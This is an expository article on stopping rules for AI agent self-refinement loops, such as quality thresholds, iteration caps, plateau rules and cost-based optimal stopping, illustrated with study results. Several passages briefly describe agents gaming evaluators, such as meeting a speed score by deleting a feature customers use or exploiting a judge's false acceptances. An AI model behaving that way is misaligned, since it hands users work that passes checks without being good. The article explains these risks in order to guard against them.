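Luck can mislead the loop as well. Training involves some randomness, so the same program can get slightly different scores in two runs. Suppose that the agent tries 100 changes, that none of them has any effect, and that it keeps every change that beats the best score so far. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score by luck. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of changes it keeps is therefore

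1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

The project history would show about four improvements to a program that had not improved. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. False improvements accumulate slowly because each lucky record is harder to beat than the last, so the expected number after 1,000 useless changes is only about 6.5. But a lucky record can also make the agent reject small changes that do help.

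Training the final program several more times would expose this kind of luck, but not changes that happen to suit the particular validation text, because that text stays the same. The model never trains on it, but the agent uses it to decide whether to keep each change, so after hundreds of decisions the program may fit quirks of that text. Detecting this requires a check on text that played no part in the decisions. The loop can still make useful progress if the real gains are much larger than these chance effects, but the last few tiny gains are the most suspect.

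### What later rounds gain and cost

Research on language models that revise their own work usually starts from Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which one model writes an answer, comments on it and uses the comments to revise it. Its developers reported improvements on tasks ranging from dialogue to code. Pan and colleagues' essay loop has the same basic form, and its results show why the model's own opinion is not enough to establish that later rounds help.

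Wu, Liu and colleagues tested a loop with a better evaluation in *GameAnything* (November 2026). They asked coding agents to add content to existing games, for example by turning a reference video into something a player could interact with. Each agent had up to two hours for its first attempt. A critic then reviewed evidence from playing the game and reported missing features, faults and anything that had stopped working. The agent then had up to one more hour to revise the game.

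A separate evaluation scored the results against criteria the agents could not see. It replayed their demonstrations and had another agent explore the game. On 40 submissions that people had also scored, its scores correlated strongly with theirs (*r* = 0.87). The evaluation still relied on a model as judge, but the agents had not used its scores as feedback.

One round of revision raised the average scores of all eight agents that tried it, both for building new content and editing existing content. Three of the agents continued for three rounds. The table gives building scores out of 100 for two of these, and for two stronger agents after a single attempt. The costs cover development but not the separate evaluation.

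| Agent | First attempt | Cost per task | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds | Score after three rounds | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 35.2 | $0.35 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 50.0 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.4 | $0.26 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 59.1 | $1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.2 | $1.84 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 84.1 | $5.96 | – | – | – | – |

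Both gains were statistically distinguishable from zero after three rounds, but neither was after the first. Someone who stopped after one unproductive round would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

However, the first round used a weaker version of the loop. For 98 of the 125 building tasks, it lasted only 40 minutes and did not give the agent lessons stored from earlier tasks. Later rounds lasted an hour and included those lessons. Some of the late acceleration may therefore reflect the better set-up rather than the agents' persistence. According to the paper, the gains also reflect extra development time as well as the critic's feedback and the stored lessons, so they cannot all be credited to better checking. DeepSeek did not follow the pattern on editing tasks, where it made most of its gains in the first round. It is also hard to predict from three rounds what would happen after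 a hundred.

Even where revision worked, it was not always the best use of money. After three rounds, DeepSeek almost matched Claude Sonnet 5.5's first attempt at a slightly lower cost, though the comparison did not equalise the time they took. Qwen gained the most from revision, so a user who looked only at its progress would have had good reason to continue. But its final game was still worse than DeepSeek's first attempt, which cost about a seventh as much.

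## The case for stopping at a stated quality threshold

A user who needed an average score of only 50 could have set that as the quality threshold and accepted DeepSeek's first attempts at the games, without asking how much revision would raise the score.

### Simon's satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) proposed that people set an aspiration level, examine options one after another and take the first that meets it. He called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Economists had traditionally assumed that a rational person compares all the available options and picks the best, but Simon objected that there was no evidence that people can do the necessary calculations when a choice is at all complex.

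One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and takes the first one that is high enough. Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. He replies that the seller may never have both offers at once, and that money beyond a certain amount may add little to the seller's satisfaction.

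The first reply is weaker for an AI agent because the program can save every draft, so an agent that continues past a report scoring 8 can still return to it. The second reply applies better. If a sound, readable report serves its readers almost as well as an excellent one, further rounds cost money for little benefit, and if the loop returns the latest version, they may also make a good draft worse.

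Simon's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a seller might start with a high price and lower it after a few low offers. A more persistent person searches more widely before settling for less. A seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the best price to hold out for, but Simon argued that people rarely have this information.

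Both kinds of adjustment are risky if the agent makes them itself. An agent that lowers the level whenever the work gets hard can finish any task by deciding that its current draft is good enough. If it raises the level after each success, the loop is endless again. The user can avoid both problems by keeping control of the level.

### How current tools apply a threshold

In Claude Code, a user can type /goal followed by a condition. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of raising a homepage's Lighthouse score to at least 90, with a limit of five tries. Lighthouse automatically tests web pages and scores them out of 100.

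Suppose the page starts with a Lighthouse score of 72. Claude compresses the images, runs Lighthouse again, gets 84 and tries to stop. A smaller, faster model then reads the condition and the conversation so far, and outputs that the condition is not yet met because 84 is below 90. Claude uses this reason to guide another turn. If the next score is 91, the smaller model accepts it and the user regains control, whereas the goal "make the homepage faster" sets no score at which Claude should stop.

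With the /goal command, the user sets the quality level and a separate model decides whether the work has reached it. According to the guide, Claude therefore no longer has to determine what is "good enough". The Ralph Wiggum plugin, by contrast, relied on Claude to announce that it had finished. The /goal command also has an exit that the plugin lacked. According to Anthropic's documentation, the evaluator can declare a condition impossible, which ends the loop and records a failure with the reason. The user can then decide whether to lower the level or try another approach. Tencent's *Keep CodeBuddy Working Until a Goal Is Met* describes a command with the same name and basic design for its own coding agent.

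Claude Code's evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only what Claude has put into the conversation. The documentation therefore recommends conditions with a measurable end state and a stated way to prove it, such as a test command that finishes without errors. It also recommends listing anything that must not change. Otherwise, an agent might reach a Lighthouse score of 90 by removing a slow feature that customers use.

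Even the limit on tries is part of the condition. Claude reports how many turns it has taken, and the evaluator, which is also a model, judges from the conversation whether to stop. This makes the limit less reliable than a counter in the program.

Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, gives a more detailed goal for a dashboard. The page must have a Lighthouse performance score of at least 92, and its largest visible element must appear in under 1.8 seconds. Claude must not change the parts of the code that other programs rely on. It must give up after two consecutive turns without improvement, so a single bad turn, like Woolf's third round, would not end the loop. It must stop after ten turns in any case.

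Osmani warns that the evaluator behind /goal checks whether the stated rules have been met, not whether the work is good. He describes an agent that is confident about a page's speed because it tested it only on a desktop computer, when the user cares about phones. A Lighthouse threshold would not reveal the mistake unless it specified the device.

GoalLoop, a plugin for the agent-building framework Strands, lets the developer choose the evaluator. One example in Strands Agents' *GoalLoop* asks for an explanation of rainbows in at most three sentences, without jargon and accessible to a 10-year-old. A model judges each answer, by default the same model that wrote it. Another example uses ordinary code to count the words. If an answer has 63 words, the code rejects it and sends the agent a message that the limit is 50. The word count is reliable, but it doesn't measure whether a child would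 understand the answer.

GoalLoop sets no limit on attempts or time unless the developer adds one, though it warns if both limits are missing. When a loop ends, the plugin records whether the answer passed and why the loop stopped. This matters because an answer returned after the last permitted attempt may look just like one that met the goal.

Anthropic also offers a version for documents and other work that needs a written rubric. The user supplies the rubric, and a separate grader checks the output against it. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* gives a default of three iterations and a maximum of 20. In an example from *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), an agent writes a research brief with citations. The grader opens every link and checks every quotation, which could catch an invented citation, and the agent revises the brief until it passes.

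### Turning "improve this summary" into conditions

Suppose a manager wants an agent to improve the summary of a 20-page report. The manager could replace that request with four conditions, each with its own check.

| Condition | Check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The summary has at most 150 words | A program counts them | The sentences may be too dense to follow |
| Every figure in it also appears in the report | A program searches the report | A correct figure may refer to the wrong year |
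| It gives the main finding, the main limitation and the recommendation | A model compares it with the report | The model may choose a limitation that the manager considers minor |
| It makes no claim that the report does not support | A model compares it with the report | The summary may omit a fact that changes the meaning |

The manager could also tell the agent not to change the report itself and, after five attempts, to return its best version and list the conditions it failed to meet.

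If the existing summary already meets all four conditions, the agent can now leave it alone. It also doesn't have to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity. Simon's 1955 paper gave each consideration its own aspiration level, as when somebody compares jobs by salary, climate and prestige. An option is satisfactory only if it meets every level. A summary with a false claim would therefore fail, whereas under an average score elegant prose could make up for the error.

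But the manager asked for an improvement, and none of the four conditions compares the new summary with the old one. A version could pass them all and still be less clear than the original. The manager could add a condition that a new reader must find the new version clearer, but a person or a model would again have to judge whether it was met.

The conditions also depend on who writes them. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalls his 1930s study of playgrounds in Milwaukee. Two officials agreed on the aims of the city's recreation programme but kept disagreeing about how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising children's play. One saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance. Neither could measure how spending contributed to the shared aim,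 so each judged it by a narrower goal from his own work. Similarly, a lawyer and a salesperson might write quite different conditions for the same summary, all of them reasonable and checkable.

### What happens without a stop

An experiment on small language models shows what a threshold can save. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the 164 Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Models of this size can run on a laptop. One model wrote a program, and an executor ran it against the benchmark's tests. If the program failed, a second model (or the same one) received the code and the error report and tried to repair it.

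McAndrews compared two versions of this loop. One stopped as soon as the program passed the tests. The other sent every program through three rounds of revision, including programs that were already correct. The table shows the results for four set-ups. The net change is the number of programs fixed in a forced round minus the number broken.

| Set-up | Correct at first | Net change in forced rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Initially correct programs broken by forced revision | Correct after up to three rounds with stopping |
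|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen writes, Llama repairs | 69 | −6, −7, −22 | 43 (62%) | 99 |
| Llama writes and repairs | 76 | −7, −9, −13 | 33 (43%) | 93 |
| Qwen writes, Llama analyses and repairs | 78 | −10, −14, −14 | 45 (58%) | 102 |
| Qwen Coder writes and repairs | 132 | −7, −10, 0 | 19 (14%) | 136 |

Forced revision broke more programs than it fixed in every round but one, where the numbers were equal. Yet the same kind of revision was useful when the loop applied it only to failing programs, because it could no longer break working ones. In the first set-up, the loop with stopping repaired 30 of the 95 programs that initially failed.

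Some test failures also gave the models more information about what was wrong than others. A typical error report might include the name of an undefined variable and its line number, and the models fixed at least half of such errors on HumanEval. They fixed at most 24% of the failures in which a program ran but gave the wrong answer. An agent that falls short of a threshold may therefore have little information about how to reach it.

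These were single runs, and McAndrews found that repeated runs gave averages 5–7% lower for the main set-ups. The models were also far weaker than those in current commercial agents, so the damage rates probably do not carry over. More fundamentally, the tests used to stop the loop also determined which programs counted as correct, so by that standard the evaluator could not make a mistake. Tests for new software usually cover only part of what the program should do.

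The result also partly supports keeping good versions. If the longer loop had saved the first program that passed and returned it at the end, it would have avoided the damage. Stopping also saves the extra rounds, but with a perfect check it does not produce a better program than the keep-best rule.

### When experts consider a draft finished

Written work seldom has a test for when to stop. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked 100 finance and business professionals to judge answers to questions about companies, such as how a firm's profit margin had changed. Each question had three versions of one answer. The original was the answer other professionals had preferred among those from three models. A language model produced the other two by revising the original, once using those professionals' written criticism and once using only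 their votes. The judges did not know which version was which.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the originals averaged 6.87, the critique-based revisions 7.33 and the vote-based revisions 7.29. Both gains were statistically significant. When the professionals preferred the critique-based revision, 52% said it needed no more work, compared with 42% for the original and 41% for the vote-based revision. These differences were not statistically significant, so they do not show that criticism produced finished answers more often.

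The gains depended much more clearly on the quality of the original answer. The weakest answers improved by up to 4 points, those rated around 7 or 8 hardly changed, and those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues attribute the losses to unnecessary restructuring, which made strong answers less specific. They recommend revising an answer only if its estimated quality is below a practical threshold.

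Some of this pattern would have appeared even if revision had done nothing. If an answer's original ratings happened to be unusually generous, its revision would tend to score lower, and if they were unusually harsh, its revision would tend to score higher. An answer rated 10 also had no room to rise. The evidence that revision helped on average is therefore stronger than the evidence, from the 2.2-point drop, that it damaged the best answers. Still, strong answers showed little sign of gaining from another round, which is enough to support leaving them alone when revision costs money.

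About ten professionals rated each question in the study, and a loop that followed this advice would need to estimate quality without asking that many people about every answer. The professionals' preferences were essentially split on 28 of the 50 questions, so a draft that one reader considers finished may need more work for another. The study also tested only one revision, so it cannot show how quality would change if an agent kept revising until someone was satisfied.

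### Retrying until a version is accepted

An evaluator that is usually right can still accept a lot of bad work when good work is rare. Suppose an agent writes a fresh version of a report on each try, each version has a 10% chance of being good, and the agent stops when the evaluator accepts one. If the evaluator accepts 5% of bad versions and rejects 10% of good ones, the accepted report will be bad about a third of the time.

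Out of 1,000 tries, about 100 would be good and 900 bad. The evaluator would accept 90 of the good ones and 45 of the bad ones, so one third of the accepted reports would be bad. Yet it would have judged 94.5% of all the versions correctly. If *p* is the chance that a try is good, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the false acceptance and false rejection rates, the bad share of accepted versions is

(1 − *p*)ρ₀ / [(1 − *p*)ρ₀ + *p*(1 − ρ₁)].

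With these numbers, that is 0.045 / 0.135, or one third. More attempts make the loop more likely to accept something eventually, but they do not change this share.

The result is worse if the task is impossible, for example because the user wants a source for a claim that no source supports. Every version is then bad, but each still has a 5% chance of acceptance. Over 20 tries, the chance of at least one acceptance is

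1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The agent would therefore appear to succeed at an impossible task 64% of the time. Limiting it to five tries reduces this to 23%, but would also end many achievable tasks too early. In the original example, the chance that the loop accepts some version would fall from about 94% with 20 tries to about 52% with five.

A more accurate check helps with both problems. If the false acceptance rate falls from 5% to 1%, the share of accepted reports that are bad falls from one third to about 9%, and the chance of accepting an impossible task within 20 tries falls from 64% to 18%. Reducing the false rejection rate from 10% to 5% only lowers the share of bad reports to 32%.

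A user who does not know whether a task is possible should also trust a late acceptance less than an early one. Suppose half of all tasks are impossible and the other half have the original 10% chance per try. A report accepted on the first try is good about 49% of the time. For one accepted on the twentieth try, the figure is about 21%, because most of the possible tasks have already produced an acceptance by then and most of the tasks still being tried are impossible.

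These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the evaluator's errors are random. A loop with feedback may do better because useful comments raise the chance of a good version. It may also do worse if the comments show the generator what the evaluator wrongly rewards, as in the essay experiment. If the evaluator always overlooks invented citations, asking it to check the same report twice will not help. A threshold therefore needs a cap on attempts as well as a check that rarely accepts bad work.

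### Choosing the level

A threshold that is too low ends useful work early. If Woolf had asked only for a program twice as fast as the first, his loop would have stopped after one round and he would have missed the hundredfold gain. Whether that mattered would depend on how he planned to use the program. A script that takes a quarter of a second may already be fast enough if it runs only once a day.

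Raising the threshold can make the accepted work less reliable, even if the evaluator becomes stricter. Suppose that only 1% of versions meet a new, higher threshold, the false acceptance rate falls from 5% to 2%, and the false rejection rate stays at 10%. About 69% of the accepted versions would then fall short of the new threshold, though some of them might have met the old one. Most acceptances would be mistakes by the evaluator because so few versions are good enough. An agent that can learn from those mistakes has more reason to exploit them if it can't meet the threshold honestly.

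Random error also makes it harder to tell what quality a score represents. In the earlier example, the average score is 6 and luck accounts for half of a draft's lead over that average. A user who wants work of quality 8 would have to require a score of 10, or have the judge grade each version several times to reduce the effect of random errors.

A vague threshold doesn't solve the original problem. Osmani gives the example of telling an agent to keep going until a user interface design is good, and asks who it should be good for and how anyone would evaluate it. If someone entered that as a /goal condition, the evaluator might still return a verdict, but it would have to apply its own standard of good design to whatever Claude had said about the design in the conversation.

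Anthropic's engineers had the same difficulty when they built a design evaluator in early 2026, and first had to develop criteria that turned subjective judgements into something a model could grade. Users can inspect such criteria and notice, for example, that they give points for an unusual layout but don't cover whether customers can find the checkout. Osmani advises against using this kind of loop when nobody can say what a finished result would look like.

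## The case for iteration caps and stopping when gains no longer repay the cost

An iteration cap can stop a loop even when nobody can say what a finished result would look like. A cap of five ends the loop after the fifth round, whatever state the draft is in. It needs no judge, and it limits the bill in advance. At 4 cents a round, five rounds cost at most 20 cents. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives a short proof that a loop with such a cap always ends, because the program adds one to a counter every round and checks it regardless of the drafts or scores. The guarantee depends on the program doing the counting, so it does not cover the limit on tries in a /goal condition.

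An iteration cap stops the loop after a set number of rounds, whether the report was finished after one or is still half done after five. Shrivastava objects that a fixed cap wastes money on easy questions and cuts off work on hard ones. A program that always runs to its cap may also break finished work, as McAndrews's forced revisions did. That is a reason to treat the cap as a maximum and use another check to end the loop sooner.

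### Where gains fade

One way to choose a cap is to run the loop on some test tasks for longer than seems necessary and see where quality levels off. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) capped its feedback loop at three rounds because quality stopped rising after about three, while processing time kept growing.

In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation*, Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in REFLECT-SQL, a system that turns questions into database queries. The system runs each query to see whether it works, and a language model judges whether it matches the question. If either check fails, a critic identifies the stage that went wrong, such as choosing the tables, and the system revises its instructions for that stage. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right answer on Spider 1.0, a standard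 set of test questions.

| Model | Before revision | After three rounds | By round six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 85 | about 95 | Level or slightly lower |
| GPT-4o | about 82 | about 94 | Level or slightly lower |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 72.4 | 89.5 | Level or slightly lower |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5 | 78.4 | 5 to 8 points lower |

Some of the later losses began with an early mistake. When the system invented a table, later rounds sometimes refined the query around that table instead of removing the table from it. Even after six rounds, which was too many, Qwen3-8B was at least 10 points better than before any revision.

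The best cap also depends on the task and the feedback. On BIRD, a harder set of questions, GPT-4o peaked in the fourth round. On Spider, feedback that pinpointed the error led to 93.8% correct answers after an average of 3.1 rounds, while feedback that indicated little more than that the query was wrong led to 90.7% after 2.3 rounds. A developer who had set the cap at two for the cruder feedback would need to raise it after improving the feedback. Mohr and colleagues recommend a moderate cap chosen for each model and benchmark.

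In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a model that repeatedly revised its own answers to test questions gained almost nothing after the first revision. The paper recommends spending the money on independent attempts or an external check rather than on further revisions.

Dixit (2026), in *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, counted successes over repeated attempts at ten types of image task, such as blurring the smallest object in a photograph, with 200 images for each type. One Gemini model planned the work, software tools carried it out, and a second Gemini model judged the result. If the second model rejected the result, the planner received the reason and tried again, up to five attempts in total. The last two columns below are calculated from Dixit's cumulative figures, assuming that only failed tasks were retried.

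| Attempt | Tasks solved so far | Chance that a retry succeeded | Retries per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | – | – |
| 2 | 70% | 21% | about 5 |
| 3 | 75% | 17% | 6 |
| 4 and 5 | 79% | about 8% each | about 12 |

The total would have levelled off somewhat even if retries had stayed equally effective, because each attempt left fewer unsolved tasks. At a constant 21%, though, it would have reached 85% by the fifth attempt. The remaining tasks were probably harder, and Dixit noticed that the planner often just reworded a failed plan.

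The exact figures deserve little weight. The study covers one agent set-up, and some late successes may be failures that the judge wrongly accepted. Dixit also reports that the agent corrected only 25–33% of initial failures, but a rise from 62% to 79% would mean it corrected about 45%.

### Stopping when progress stalls

A plateau rule ends the loop when recent rounds have gained too little. It usually has two settings. The minimum improvement keeps tiny fluctuations from counting as progress, and the patience window is the number of unproductive rounds allowed. Osmani's dashboard goal, for example, had a patience of two, which would have let Woolf's loop continue past its slow third round.

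Song, Pfister and Song (2026), in *VQQA*, use such a rule in a loop that rewrites the prompt for a video generator. In each round, one model asks questions about the new video, another answers them and scores each aspect, and a third rewrites the prompt to fix the faults. A separate rater scores from 0 to 100 how well the video matches the original prompt. The loop stops when the best score so far reaches a target, such as 100, or when

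*S*\*(*t*) − *S*\*(*t* − *k*) ≤ ε,

where *S*\*(*t*) is the best score up to round *t*, *k* is the patience window and ε is the minimum improvement.

With a window of three rounds, the loop stopped after about four rounds on average across 1,400 prompts. Most of the gains on an independent benchmark had also appeared by then. However, the average partly reflects Song and colleagues' choice of window, because the rule can't compare scores three rounds apart until those rounds have happened.

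They also found that returning the latest video instead of the highest-rated one lowered the benchmark average by about one point. In another test, they gave the model that rewrote the prompts the rater's score, and average quality fell from 53.8 to 53.1. The whole drop came from one of the two models tested, while the other did very slightly better with the score. This is therefore only weak evidence that a score used for stopping works better when it is hidden from the generator.

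*Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a plateau rule to revising long scripts. The system first revises the plot and the details together. Once a round raises the script's score by less than 1 point out of 100, it revises only details such as dialogue. It stops after three retries without a gain of at least 1 point, or at a maximum number of rounds, and keeps the best version. Xie and colleagues chose the 1-point threshold after experiments in which it kept small fluctuations in the score from triggering more revisions.

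One script rose from 56 to 86 points in six rounds. When Xie and colleagues made competing systems continue past their own plateaus for as long as the researchers' system ran, the competitors' final scores fell. The researchers attribute this to edits that contradicted other parts of the script. A language model gave these scores, but 42 professional scriptwriters also compared scripts without knowing which version was which. They preferred the revised scripts to the originals in at least 86% of comparisons on every criterion. This is good evidence that revision helped, though it doesn't show that the rule stopped revision at the right round.

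A plateau can be harder to recognise when the program discards failed revisions. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) studies loops that improve a reusable prompt or set of instructions. The program tests each proposed version on a fixed set of questions and adopts it only if it produces more correct answers than the current version. If the program rejects several proposals in a row, the best score stays flat, whether those proposals were nearly as good as the current version or much worse.

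Their rule therefore uses the results of every proposal, including the rejected ones. For each question, the program records *X* = 1 if the new version corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one and 0 if nothing changes. It then updates a running total, *W*, that works like the winnings from a bet that the proposals no longer gain enough:

new *W* = old *W* × [1 + λ(ε − *X*)].

Here ε is the smallest average gain worth having, which Yin and colleagues set at one percentage point, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, the winnings are multiplied by 1.202 when a right answer becomes wrong, by 0.802 when a wrong answer becomes right, and by 1.002 when an answer is unchanged. The program starts a new bet in every round so that early successes don't hide a later stall, and it stops when the winnings from any bet have grown twentyfold. It then returns the version from just before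 that bet began, because the start of the bet is the best estimate of when worthwhile progress ended.

In one run, the rule stopped the loop in round 4 of a possible 40 and returned the version from round 1. This used 91.6% fewer tokens (the units of text providers charge for) than the full run, and the returned version answered 82.43% of new questions correctly, compared with 82.00% for the full run. If proposals remain worthwhile, a false alarm takes at least 20 rounds on average, but any one can come much earlier. The method also assumes that once progress becomes too slow, it stays slow, though Yin and colleagues point out that further improvement sometimes follows an apparent plateau.

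### Stopping when the text settles

A program can also compare the drafts themselves, which takes less work because it doesn't need a judge. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly refined the abstracts of machine-learning papers. It made most of its edits in the first few rounds and only small ones after that. The paper suggests stopping when the number of edits and the length of the text have levelled off.

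A model may run out of changes to make while the text is still bad. It may also keep changing the text without improving it, as GPT-4o did with its system prompt in Stroganov's experiment. A stopping rule based on word changes might never have stopped it.

Shrivastava compares the meaning of successive drafts instead of their wording. A small model converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program calculates the distance between the lists. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. In the experiment, one model wrote answers to questions from supplied passages and the same model, acting as critic, suggested improvements. From the second round onwards, the program went through these checks in order:

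1. If the critic has approved the answer, stop.
2. If the distance has been below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, stop.
3. If the judge's quality score has not risen, stop.
4. If the loop has reached six rounds, stop.

A user can switch off any of the first three checks but not the last, which guarantees that the loop ends.

One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. It needed only a yes or no, but the answer grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds. The distances between successive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the second check would end the loop after round four. The table compares several rules on 60 test questions. Six rounds gave an average quality score of 0.670 on a scale from 0 to 1.

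| Stop rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's approval, with a cap of six | 6.0 | Same | 0.000 |
| Change in meaning, with a cap of six | 3.9 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
| All four checks | 2.4 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | 170% more | +0.115 |

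The rule based on meaning saved money, but a cap of three rounds saved more, with about the same quality. The version with all four checks needed fewer rounds than either, but it cost more than twice as much as running all six rounds because the judge had to score every draft. Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, similar to the essay experiment, where the judge could always find something else to improve.

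None of the practical rules changed quality by a statistically significant amount. The test also favoured early stopping, since the answers were short and often complete in the first draft. An 8-billion-parameter model both wrote and judged the answers, so the scores were noisy. Shrivastava takes the result in the last row as evidence that most of the possible improvement lies in finding the best round. But some of that 0.115 must be luck, because this method picks the highest of several noisy scores and reports that same score as the result.

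In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that stops a coding agent when its own tests have passed twice without any change to the code in between. In 386 runs, the rule saved 23% of the cost, while the share of tasks solved fell by 1.0 percentage point. The results did not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

The loss from early stopping depended on whether the agent would have gone on to change its code. The same model ran in two agent programs. In mini-SWE-agent, it would have changed its code after the stopping point in only 10% of the stopped runs, and the loss was 0.3 points. In SWE-agent, the figures were 40% and 2.8 points.

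### Weighing another round against its cost

All these rules depend on settings that somebody has to choose, such as six rounds or a gain of 1 point. The marginal-gain rule instead compares the expected value of another round with its cost. *TUMIX* (2025), which describes a group of agents that revise their answers after reading one another's, states this rule. In practice, TUMIX uses a language model to decide when to stop, after a minimum of two rounds. This gave nearly the same accuracy for 49% of the cost.

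Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, work out the rule mathematically. Let *x* be the best score so far, from 0 to 1, and *v* the value of a score of 1. If the program stops, the user gets a result worth *vx*. Another round costs *c* and produces a new version. The program keeps whichever version scores higher, so the new best score, *x*′, is never lower than *x*.

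Suppose the loop can run for at most *N* rounds. After *k* rounds, the value of having a score of *x* and making the best decisions from then on is

*V*ₖ(*x*) = max{*vx*, −*c* + E[*V*ₖ₊₁(*x*′)]}.

This is called a Bellman equation. The first option is to stop. The second is to pay for another round and then face the same choice with a new score, and E means the average over the scores that the round might produce. After the last round the program has to stop, so *V*ₙ(*x*) = *vx*, where *n* = *N*. Working backwards from there, the final round is worth running only if

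*v* × E[*x*′ − *x*] > *c*,

which means that the expected gain must be worth more than the round costs.

Earlier decisions look harder, because a round whose expected gain is less than its cost might still make a later one worthwhile. With diminishing returns, this can't happen. If the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, and the score never falls, then once a round isn't worth its cost, no later round will be either. The program therefore only has to compare the next round's expected gain with its cost, and the score at which it should stop is the same however many rounds are left.

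That score is a quality threshold, but the user doesn't have to guess it. Unlike Simon's house seller, a program can estimate the probabilities it needs from earlier runs of the same loop.

### An example with a four-cent round

Suppose a full score is worth $1, each round costs 4 cents, and the first draft scores 0.40. The first round raises the score by 0.20, and each later round adds half as much as the one before.

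| Round | Gain in score | Value of the gain | Value minus cost of the round | Net total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 20¢ | +16¢ | 16¢ |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10¢ | +6¢ | 22¢ |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5¢ | +1¢ | 23¢ |
| 4 | 0.025 | 2.5¢ | −1.5¢ | 21.5¢ |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 1.25¢ | −2.75¢ | 18.75¢ |

The rule stops after round three, with a net gain of 23 cents. After ten rounds the score would have risen by almost 0.40, but the rounds would have cost 40 cents, leaving a net gain of about zero. Because the score would still have risen in every round, a program that stopped only when the score no longer rose would have lost the whole net gain by then.

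In this example the score approaches 0.80, and each round closes half the remaining distance. From a score of *x*, the expected gain is (0.80 − *x*)/2, and its value equals the 4-cent cost of another round when *x* = 0.72. The loop continues after round two, when the score is 0.70, and stops after round three, when it reaches 0.75. If a full score were worth $10 instead of $1, the threshold would be 0.792 and the loop would run for six rounds. If a full score were worth only 10 cents, even the first revision would cost more than it was worth.

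A cap of three rounds does equally well on this task, but not on one that follows the same pattern from a first draft scoring 0.70. On that task, one round is enough to pass the threshold and gives a net gain of 1 cent, while three rounds would lose 3.25 cents.

### The test on coding tasks

Hammar and colleagues tested their rule on EffiBench, a set of programming problems. A program scored 0 if it failed the tests, and otherwise scored higher for using less time and memory. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 each revised their solutions to 50 problems for ten rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, but every round cost roughly the same, between 0.25 and 1 cent depending on the model.

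The researchers used these runs to estimate how much another round would raise any given score, then used simulation to find the best threshold. They tested it on 50 other problems against fixed caps of one to six rounds and an earlier method that also adapts its threshold, using four different values for a full score. Their threshold had the highest average value after costs for every model at all four values. The best fixed cap allowed more rounds when a full score was worth more.

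The result supports setting the threshold from costs, but the test favoured the method because the new problems came from the same benchmark as those used to estimate the gains, and the program used the same score to decide when to stop as was used to measure its success. A user with a different kind of task would first have to collect new runs to estimate the gains. The user must also put a price on quality, which is easier for code that saves a known amount of computing time than for an essay. Yang and colleagues use a similar formula, but report cost and success separately instead of choosing one price for all users.

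### Stuck tasks, misleading scores and slow starts

The rule estimates the gain from the next round using only the current score. If a program fails its tests and scores 0, the estimated gain is large, because low scores usually improve quickly. The estimate is the same after nine failed repairs as after none, so on an impossible task the rule would allow repairs to continue until the cap. A patience window would end the loop earlier.

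A more basic limitation is that the rule treats the score as quality. In Wahi's production system, the judge's approval rose by 57 points although the system had become no more precise at identifying defects. If full approval were worth $1, the rule would count that rise as a gain of 57 cents. The rule can identify rounds that cost more than they add to the score, but not scores that rise for the wrong reason. The keep-best rule doesn't help either, because it keeps the version with the highest score. Wu and colleagues address the separate problem of when to stop if the evaluator itself makes mistakes.

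The assumption of diminishing returns can also fail. Some tasks may improve late even when the average gain shrinks from round to round, as the games in *GameAnything* did after an almost unproductive first round. Suppose the first round will add 0.01 to the score and the second 0.20, with the same prices as before. A program that looks only one round ahead compares a gain of 1 cent with a cost of 4 cents and stops. Running both rounds would have gained 21 cents at a cost of 8 cents. A program that used the full Bellman equation would continue, but only if earlier runs had shown that late gains were likely.

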